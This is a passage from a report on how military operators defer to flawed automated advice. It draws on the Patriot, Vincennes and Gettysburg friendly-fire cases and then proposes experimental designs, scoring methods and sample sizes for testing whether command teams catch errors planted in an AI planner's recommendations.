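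The direction of an effect is easier to establish than its size. Researchers can vary the people, tasks, measures and settings, and check whether the effect stays in the same direction. Egami and Hartman developed a statistical test for this purpose. The basic logic is that if an effect were equally likely to go either way in each of five independent studies, all five would show an increase only one time in 32. Such agreement would still be weak evidence about combat if all five studies used safe, rested participants, because danger could reverse the effect.

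For time pressure, even the direction is uncertain, since Cao's experiments usually found less reliance when people had less time to reconsider.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each launch, so the system works much like a decision aid. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

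A British Tornado was the first aircraft lost. It was descending toward its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23 when a Patriot crew detected it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. Patriot sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

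The computer had misclassified the Tornado partly because its criteria were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had little help in spotting the mistake because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

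It is debatable whether this crew deferred. The request for identification was a real check, because a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch. But the computer had already counted the missing reply as a reason to classify the object as hostile, so the crew had no independent evidence, and they may not have had time to get any. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

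The British inquiry nevertheless listed training as a contributory factor. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practiced recognizing generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

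Commanders had meanwhile decided to require a second look before each launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how that precaution failed. Batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired, and its missile hit a Navy F/A-18 flying where the ballistic missile was expected to be, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

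According to Hawley, nobody decided to shoot. Counting accepted recommendations would have missed the error, and a questionnaire about trust probably would have too, because the director had misunderstood what his order would do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported an official finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley believes the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The public summary of the inquiry did not explain the violations, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

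### How trust in Patriot outran its reliability

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage. Crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of their 11 engagements was against their own side. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently because he includes the F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery.

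Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and crews shot down about one in 20,000. Even this very low rate mattered because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

If Patriot detected every enemy missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, more than 99.9 percent of its warnings would be correct in an exercise with 50 missiles and 50 friendly flights. In the war, with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would give nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so only about 69 percent would be correct. A crew whose trust was perfectly calibrated in the exercise could therefore trust the warnings far too much in the war, even if the system's error rates stayed the same.

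The Defense Science Board made a similar point without these invented rates. It described Patriot as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Hawley traces the Army's trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. Hawley argues that the Army grew complacent and afterwards gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. This resembles the laboratory finding that busy people monitor automation less well when it has been consistently reliable, but Hawley is describing an institution, and nobody measured how closely its crews monitored the automation.

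Hawley has a personal stake in the matter, since he had warned colleagues about automatic mode and they had ignored him. But he made the warning in a 1992 paper, so it was not hindsight. He based it on existing research into people and automation and on his own experience of air defense. By his account, a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

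Exercises had also revealed part of the problem. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region. The Defense Science Board said the same of many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the fault. These artificial events had given the Army accurate evidence about its equipment, but it had neither repaired the equipment nor taught its crews to expect the resulting false alarms.

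Since the war, the Army has taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. A test can evidently reproduce this kind of combat error without putting anyone in danger, if the organizers let events surprise the crew.

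Trust can also fall too far after a failure. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. A similar restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

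### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with displays and can automate much of the process of engaging a target. The official inquiry found that the system's data were accurate, so the crew had not trusted a faulty computer.

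The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes a crew in the middle of a gunfight with Iranian boats. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, and flew toward the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the airliner was detected. He had known of the possible threat for only about four minutes.

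The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter after an operator picked up a military identification signal and connected it to the airliner. The signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights. This check could have led the crew to reject the identification, but the sailor did not find Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its route crossed a time zone.

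As the aircraft came closer, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending quickly toward the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console, but he passed on the reports without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the people who made the reports. He had deferred to his colleagues rather than to the computer's altitude reading, which was correct.

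The inquiry's medical experts suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" had misled the crew member who made the reports. People in this state expect an attack and unconsciously reject conflicting evidence. Ding puts more weight on the display's design. Aegis showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

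Ding takes another possible explanation from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who looked up the old number would then have seen an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. In that case, the computer would have contributed to the mistake even though its sensor readings were correct.

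Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because a hostile aircraft at the airliner's true altitude could still have attacked. Rogers had permission to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but at first he held his fire because he had no electronic emissions to confirm that it was a fighter.

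Earlier tests of Aegis had given crews little practice in deciding whether an approaching aircraft was a threat, because crews could deduce the direction, timing and type of the threat. Ding cites a government audit, based on interviews from before the shootdown, which found that threats in these tests came from a predictable area. Crews could also tell that a test was about to start when other aircraft left the range.

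### Reported wartime use since 2023

The best documented recent case also involved Aegis. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarizes the official investigation, reports that the ship's crew mistook a returning Navy jet for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. The two people aboard ejected and survived. The ship's crew then fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

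The system that should have identified the jets as friendly was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this. They may have made the same mistake as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, by taking the lack of a signal from a broken device as a sign of an enemy. Gettysburg's data link with other forces had also failed repeatedly. But the Navy concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had a better chance of discovering the mistake than the Patriot crew seem to have had.

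Some of the causes were human. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", among other things, which suggests that people who might have challenged the identification did not do so strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about a whole command team under attack than about trust in software.

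There is less public evidence about newer AI aids. Neither Admiral Cooper's public assurance about final decisions nor the figures on staff size show how often officers using the Maven Smart System reject a target.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that they said marked suspected militants as targets in Israel's war in Gaza. Some described checks of these targets that lasted only seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

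Anonymous officers may reveal practices that their superiors would hide, but outsiders cannot tell whether the officers' units were typical. The military knows much more about its own procedures but has an interest in defending them. Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they do not show how many wrong targets a longer check would have caught. But a check lasting seconds makes officers likely to defer to the AI, because it leaves little time to compare a name with other intelligence.

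### What incident records leave out

A wrong recommendation usually enters the public record only if someone acts on it and causes harm. If the Patriot crew in Kuwait had doubted the symbol and waited, the Tornado would probably have landed safely and no board of inquiry would have met.

An acceptance rate can't be calculated from shootdowns alone, because they don't show how many false warnings were rejected. If one air defense force received 100 false warnings and rejected 98, while another received two and rejected neither, both would have two shootdowns on record. Yet the first would have accepted 2 percent of the wrong advice and the second all of it.

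Some evidence suggests that Patriot made many harmless errors in 2003. Ding reports that pilots feared flying where Patriots were operating because the radars so often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, but that figure does not show how many produced a false warning or how many warnings crews rejected.

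The records also lack an unaided baseline, so nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the same crews would have shot down if they had classified every object themselves. They might have recognized the Tornado, or they might have made more mistakes with so many flights to classify. According to Hawley, defending against ballistic missiles is so fast and complex that people need more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides. Turning the automation off could have saved the three airmen but also let a missile through.

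The first account of an incident can also be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements about Flight 655 with the later inquiry. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing and inside the corridor. Investigators could correct the crew's account because Aegis had recorded its data. If a headquarters does not save what its AI planner displayed, investigators may have only the staff's memories.

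Later reports have their own gaps. Ding argues that boards of inquiry tend to avoid implicating the officials who buy military systems. His own theory blames software development, so he has a reason to stress this tendency, but the Vincennes report does refer to Captain Rogers more than 70 times without ever mentioning RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

Information can also arrive too late to help other units. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee lists a 12-month delay in the Tornado inquiry, partly because it was difficult to get usable technical data from the United States. The American findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

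### Laboratory findings against the combat record

The table compares the main laboratory findings with these cases. "Supports" means that the combat evidence agrees with the finding's direction or shows that the behavior occurs, not that the laboratory percentages apply in war.

| Laboratory finding | Combat evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes act on wrong automated advice | A Patriot crew fired at the Tornado after the computer misclassified it | Supports |
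| People monitor automation less closely when it has been consistently reliable | Hawley describes growing complacency about Patriot after 1991 | Weakly supports |
| People check more after they experience a failure | Commanders required a second look after the loss of the Tornado | Weakly supports |
| Having more people involved does not reliably stop an error | Officers on Vincennes repeated a false report; Gettysburg's crew lacked forceful backup | Supports |
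| Practice with one kind of failure may not protect against another | Patriot crews still made errors when later tests went off script | Silent on combat; later tests agree |
| Time pressure can increase acceptance of bad advice | Crews had minutes or less, but there were no comparable slow decisions | Silent |
| People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare | Nobody counted the false warnings that crews rejected | Silent |
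| Stated trust is a poor guide to behavior | Nobody had measured the crews' trust beforehand | Silent |
| Cadets followed 8.3 percent of wrong AI advice | Nobody knows how much wrong advice crews received | Silent |

Extra checking after a failure is weak evidence of reduced trust, partly because commanders ordered it. An officer ordered to check more may trust the system as much as before. The F/A-18 case also shows that an added step is not always a useful check, since the launchers' standby setting gave the tactical director a new way to make a mistake.

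None of the verdicts is "contradicts", but these records would rarely reveal a contradiction. If combat made officers much better at rejecting bad advice, the main result would be aircraft that landed safely and targets that nobody struck, and investigators seldom write reports about those.

The cases are evidence against the prediction that people under attack will always trust the computer. The crew of the Vincennes were under attack and had accurate data on their screens, but they believed one another instead.

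## Study designs that would expose deference to flawed advice

Combat records rarely include the wrong recommendations that officers reject. In a study, researchers can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, then count both rejections and acceptances. They can also have comparable teams do the same work without the AI aid. Doing this is harder in conditions close enough to war for the results to matter.

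### Kass's four requirements

Richard Kass spent seven years as chief of analysis in the experimentation program of Joint Forces Command, which ran Millennium Challenge. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), an article drawn from his book *The Logic of Warfighting Experiments* (2006), gives four requirements for a valid experiment. He illustrates them with a two-day exercise in which a unit looks for targets with its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second.

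- The participants must be able to use the new capability. If the new sensors break down or the operators barely know how to work them, nobody should expect more detections.
- The researchers must be able to detect a change. If the targets and the weather vary a lot, a real improvement can get lost in the noise.
- They must be able to isolate its cause. The operators might find more targets on the second day because they practiced on the first.
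- They must be able to relate the result to actual operations, which calls for real units and an enemy that reacts.

Briefing slides from the Army Test and Evaluation Command use the same four requirements and list the main threat to each. The threat listed for the first is equipment that did not work or that nobody used. If an AI planner keeps crashing and the staff gives up on it, researchers learn nothing about how the staff treats its advice.

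According to Kass, no single experiment can fully satisfy all four requirements, because meeting one works against the others. Researchers want every team to face the same problems and enemy moves so that they can detect a change and isolate its cause. But they also want an enemy free to choose its own moves, so that the result relates to war, and then no two teams face the same problem. Training creates a similar conflict. A staff that the developers have coached for a week can use the planner well, but it no longer resembles a headquarters that received the software last month.

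Kass recommends a series of experiments that make up for one another's weaknesses. Computer simulations without human players are the best way to detect and isolate a change, since researchers can rerun the same battle many times. But because no officers take part, researchers can learn which planning errors would lose a battle, but not whether anyone would catch them. Simulators with real staffs reproduce military decision-making more closely, although Kass warns that people often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent. Field experiments are the most realistic but also the hardest to repeat.

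An army could begin with individual officers in a simulator, each judging many standard problems. It could then test whole command teams, and finally plant a few errors in a brigade's rotation at the National Training Center. Grossman (1995), in *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, argued that the center's high-stress environment was a significant source of data, but warned that a single experimental rotation would limit the usefulness of the numbers.

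A small field result can still be informative alongside a larger simulator study. Suppose a brigade at the center receives five bad recommendations and accepts three. Five cases are far too few to estimate an acceptance rate. But if such brigades accepted only 5 percent of bad advice, and the decisions were independent, the chance of accepting three or more out of five would be about one in 860. The result would be consistent with a simulator study that had found 40 percent acceptance, but very hard to reconcile with a claim that trained brigades nearly always catch the planner's mistakes.

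In advice that sounds like a defense of success-oriented exercises, Kass suggests that a large exercise use the scenario in which the new capability has the best chance, because a capability that fails there would most likely fail elsewhere too. The same logic applies to people checking advice. If a rested staff with good communications accepts bad plans, a tired staff under jamming is unlikely to do better. But if the rested staff catches every bad plan, the exercise shows little about how the tired staff would perform.

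### A study of whole command teams

Suppose an army wants to know whether time pressure makes command teams accept more bad advice from an AI planner. Each team has a commander and nine staff officers and works in a simulator for two days.

The army randomly selects existing teams from those available, so that enthusiasts cannot select themselves. It can order officers to attend an exercise, but each officer should decide whether researchers may use data about them. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for consent, so that no superior learns who refused. The researchers would delete the individual answers of any officer who refused. They could not cleanly remove that officer's influence on the team's decisions, so the consent form has to explain what will happen to the records of those decisions. If many officers refuse, the sample is again self-selected, and the researchers should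 publish the number of refusals.

The researchers then pair teams of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair works at a normal pace and which works under severe time pressure. According to a discussion of operational testing from the National Academies Press, comparing two systems in similar environments is more precise because the environment contributes less to the difference between them. Matching teams by experience improves precision in the same way.

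Every team takes only the training course that any headquarters would get with the planner. The researchers tell the officers that the planner can be wrong and that the study may include deliberate errors, but not how many or when.

When a problem arrives, each officer privately writes down a judgment, and the commander records a preliminary choice. The team then sees the planner's recommendation, which the software has randomly selected in advance to be sound or wrong. The team can discuss it, open reports, call other units or ask for another option before the commander accepts, changes or rejects it. A log records every report the team opens, and observers note any question that could have led to a rejection.

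If the intelligence officer had privately written down the right answer and the commander still approved a bad plan, the private judgments would show that the team had the knowledge to avoid the mistake but did not use it. A record of the commander's decisions could not show this. The Navy complained of a similar failure on USS Gettysburg, a lack of forceful backup.

Swaroop's puzzle experiment suggests that people may defer less when they write down their own judgment first. The recommendation should therefore appear immediately for half of the problems, as it probably would in a busy headquarters. The difference in acceptance between the two halves would show how much this way of measuring deference had changed it.

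Each team also solves some problems with the planner switched off, and the researchers rotate the problems so that some teams solve each one with the planner and others without it. First judgments cannot fully replace this unaided baseline, because officers who know that advice is coming may not try as hard. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, shows why the baseline matters. On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66 percent of the time, and participants recruited online 75.5 percent. People who saw no suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same questions, but they still made mistakes that the AI could not have caused.

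A human opponent commands the enemy, chooses his own actions and can win. This makes it harder to plant errors in the AI's advice, because a reckless plan can succeed if the enemy is somewhere else. The researchers therefore need recommendations that are wrong on the evidence available when the team decides, whatever the enemy does next. Judges who do not know which recommendations contain planted errors should confirm this beforehand. The researchers can keep the problems comparable by starting each one from a fixed situation and letting the opponent play freely from there.

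Before the first team arrives, the researchers register the main measure, the rules for excluding data and the planned analysis. They commit to publishing the result even if the planner, the teams or the study itself does badly. Registration would make it difficult to define success so that no result could count against the concept, as the planners of Millennium Challenge did.

### Obvious, plausible and expected errors

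The errors planted in the AI's advice should vary in how hard they are to catch and in why an officer might miss them. If every error were a route across a destroyed bridge, the study would measure only how well officers check whether bridges are intact.

An obvious error conflicts with something already on the main display, such as a route through a minefield marked on the map. A plausible error shows up only when someone compares two sources. For example, the planner might recommend a fast advance that looks fine on the map, although the logistics report shows that the fuel trucks can't keep up. A third kind of error agrees with what the commander already believes. If the commander expects an attack from the north, the planner recommends moving the reserve there, even though patrols have reported enemy engineers clearing a road in the east.

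Errors that match a commander's expectations take more preparation, because the researchers don't know what each commander will expect. They can write a northern and an eastern version of the problem, ask the commander for a forecast, and then load the version in which the forecast is wrong. They should include these cases because a commander has the least reason to question advice that agrees with him. The crew member on USS Vincennes who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending may have been seeing the attack he expected.

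Mistakes that the planner has really made are better test material than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot or may read differently from the planner's usual output. Developers' records should supply plenty of candidates, judging by the DASH 2 tool that assigned an infrared weapon under cloud. Before the study, researchers can show a mixture of natural and edited recommendations to officers who are not taking part. If those officers can pick out the edited ones, the researchers need to rewrite them.

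### Scoring good and bad advice separately

A team that rejected every recommendation would resist all the planner's bad advice and get no benefit from the good. A team that accepted everything would do the reverse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two scores, both of which depend on knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice:

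- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The study tested the scores on 200 people recruited online, one of whom was later excluded. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw a program's verdict, and could then change their answer. The program was right on half of the reviews. For half of the participants, it also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict.

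Without the highlighting, people switched to the program's correct answer in 29.6 percent of the cases where they had first been wrong, and kept their own correct answer against bad advice 71.9 percent of the time. With the highlighting, the figures were 38.9 and 69.5 percent. The increase in the first was barely statistically significant, and the small decrease in the second was not significant. The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more vulnerable to bad advice.

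Other interventions improve one score but worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were better at accepting correct advice than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case. But they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who received no explanation. Measuring only the acceptance of correct advice would have made the examples look like an improvement.

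An overall score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised people's overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An army that saw only the overall improvement might assume its officers had become better at catching mistakes.

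This example, with invented numbers, shows how the scoring might work for ten command teams, each of which receives 16 sound recommendations and four wrong ones after recording a first judgment.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of all wrong recommendations | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first judgments that the commander kept, out of those followed by wrong advice | 24 of 30 (80%) |
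| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first judgments that the commander corrected, out of those followed by sound advice | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Checking | Wrong recommendations for which the team opened a report that exposed the flaw, out of all wrong recommendations | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Unused knowledge | Cases in which a staff officer had privately written the right answer, out of those where the planner was wrong and the commander began and ended with the same mistake | 4 of 9 (44%) |

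These teams accepted 38 percent of the wrong advice, even though their relative self-reliance was 80 percent. The scores differ because in ten of the 40 cases the commander had made the same mistake before the planner did, and in nine of those the commander stuck with it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. That is reasonable for a measure of reliance, but an army should still count them because they are the cases in which the planner's advice matches a commander's mistaken expectation.

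The unaided baseline helps interpret those nine cases. If commanders without the planner also stick with the same mistake nine times out of ten, the planner's agreement did little harm. If they usually reconsider after talking to their staff, the planner's agreement probably led the commanders who used it to end that conversation early.

### What questionnaires can add

In the hotel review experiment, average trust in the program was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, but people's use of correct advice rose by nine percentage points with the highlighting. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this change.

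*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behavior (the square of the correlation). An army could use such answers to predict roughly which officers will follow advice most often, but they provide little evidence of whether those officers follow it when it is wrong.

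In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the studies also collected subjective measures, which can still usefully supplement behavioral ones. In the command team study, a short questionnaire could identify officers who accepted the planner's advice while privately doubting it. Such cases might point to a problem with the schedule or the chain of command that better software would not fix.

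Raees and Papangelis also report that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the task or in AI. Researchers have fairly well-developed methods for measuring deference, but have mostly tried them on people unlike commanders.

### How many teams the study needs

Suppose that teams working at a normal pace accept 20 percent of wrong advice, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40 percent under time pressure. They accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it exists. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in a standard formula for the number of independent decisions per group:

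*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

These must be decisions about wrong advice, because decisions about sound advice reveal so little about deference.

Decisions by the same team are not independent. A commander who is careful in one decision will probably be careful in the next, so a team's fourth decision adds less information than a decision by a new team would. If each team makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 150 decisions, or 38 teams, in each of the two groups, and 76 teams in total.

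Giving each team more wrong advice only slightly reduces the number of teams needed. With ten wrong recommendations per team instead of four, the researchers would still need 30 teams per group. They would need at least 24 however many recommendations they used, because past a certain point they only learn more about the same commanders. Smaller effects require many more teams. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent with four decisions per team, they would need about 139 teams per group.

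A better way to save money is to have every team work at both paces. Each team is then compared with itself, so differences in how careful the teams are cancel out. If the correlation is still 0.3 and each team makes two decisions about wrong advice at each pace, the study needs about 28 teams in total.

Using each team for both sessions reduces the number of teams needed, but a team that discovers a bad recommendation in the morning may check more closely all afternoon, as the Berlin students did after an early failure. If the morning was slow and the afternoon hurried, this extra checking would hide some of the effect of time pressure. Having half of the teams start with the hurried session would balance the order, but teams that had already found an error by the planner would still be warier in their second session. An army with only 30 teams to spare should probably accept that problem,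 while one with 80 could avoid it by using each team only once.

Sample size also limits how many questions one study can answer. If each team received one plausible error and one expected error, comparing the two would take about 56 teams, again assuming a difference between 20 and 40 percent. A study of 28 teams could include every kind of error but could reliably compare them only if the differences were very large.

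### Fictional threats in airport screening

Even a large simulator study lasts only a few days for each team. To follow people for years, researchers would have to seed errors into their ordinary work. Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how X-ray machines insert prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. Screeners, who rarely see a real bomb, have to find these fictional threats during a normal shift.

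Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the machine shows one message when a screener misses a projected threat image and another when the screener finds it. The machine records every response. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

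The scores appear to measure real differences between screeners, but only after many images. In a study listed by CASRA, a Swiss airport security research center, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. Screeners' records on these images predicted how they did in covert tests. A score needed about 100 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means that luck plays no part. The data followed the standard formula relating reliability to the number of images, which gives a reliability of only about 0.19 for a score based on ten images.

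If planning decisions are similarly noisy, four or even ten seeded errors would be too few to judge an officer fairly. An officer who received one a week would need about two years to build up a useful individual score. Estimates for a headquarters or an entire army would take much less time because they can pool results from many officers. An army needs these group estimates to decide how far it can rely on its staffs to catch mistakes.

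Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted images from their airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34 percent either contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent of the images of bags. The average detection rate at that airport was 88 percent. Some of those detections may have come from spotting bad editing, which would not help screeners find a real gun.

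Officers might learn to spot errors seeded in an AI planner's recommendations without learning anything about routes. For example, an edited recommendation might show a new route with the old travel time, and officers might learn to look for such mismatches.

A program of seeded errors can also fail administratively. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14 percent of US airports reported no results from inserted images in fiscal year 2013. Some had bought new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible, and the function stayed off for an extended period. Others had older machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff did not upload them by hand. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and did not analyze national trends. GAO recommended that the agency make airports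 submit complete results. An army that updates its planning software every few weeks could easily lose its seeded errors to the same kind of incompatibility.

Inserting targets also changes the behavior being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, known targets apparently reduced misses by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Airports can accept this effect because they never stop inserting images, so their scores describe screeners who always expect another one. If an army seeded errors for six months and then stopped, its scores would overstate how vigilant people would be afterward.

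The airport precedent is also imperfect because a screener who misses a fictional bomb causes no harm. An officer who accepts a bad route planted as a test has approved a real movement, and someone has to cancel it before the trucks leave.

### Cost, safety and damaged trust

A study of 76 ten-person teams for two days would take 1,520 officer-days, and the version in which every team works at both paces would take 560. Capstone 6 involved roughly 10,000 soldiers, so a single day of it took more than six times the larger figure. This comparison somewhat understates the study's demands, since a division's operations officer is harder to spare than most soldiers, and the study also needs opponents, judges and people to write convincing errors. But armies already pay for command post exercises every year, and planting the errors in those would avoid much of the cost.

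Commanders may complain about losing training time, and with good reason if their staff spends two days filling in forms for researchers. They have less reason to complain if the staff spends those days fighting a human opponent and learns afterwards which of the planner's mistakes it missed, because people learn to catch a type of failure by experiencing it. Studies should therefore keep the forms short and leave plenty of time for the debriefing.

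Officers might come to distrust a planner after catching it in errors it did not make. A message like the one screeners see would reduce this risk by telling the officers which recommendation was a test, though some may still remember the mistake better than the message. Researchers can check for this distrust by comparing how often teams accept sound advice before and after the study, and they can tell teams the planner's true error rate during the debriefing.

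Officers may also fear for their careers. If a general can see which colonel approved a plan that relied on the destroyed bridge, colonels will check the planner more closely during the study than they would in service, or will refuse good advice to be safe. The researchers should withhold individual results from superiors and promotion boards. This is stricter than the practice at airports, where supervisors use the scores to order retraining, because the aim here is to observe how officers normally behave.

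Seeded errors are dangerous in live exercises, where an order can move real vehicles or fire real weapons. The software should withdraw a seeded recommendation as soon as the commander accepts it, and a safety officer who knows about every seeded error should be able to stop any resulting order. The errors should concern only matters that leave time for correction, such as the next day's route, and never live fire. An army should not seed errors in combat, but it could save every recommendation with the data behind it and later ask independent officers to judge a random sample, including recommendations that the staff rejected. This would capture natural errors that incident reports omit, although the judges would sometimes disagree about what the right decision was.

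Participants may guess that the study is about bad advice, especially if the consent form mentions deliberate errors. Hiding the errors would be worse, because officers who discovered the deception might not trust the next study or the next planner. It would be better to measure how much participants' suspicion affects the results. Some teams could receive the same warning but no seeded errors, which would show how much they check when they have found no errors. Researchers can also ask all participants afterwards what they thought the study was for. If teams that guessed correctly resisted much more bad advice than the others, the overall rate of resistance is probably higher than it would be in ordinary service.

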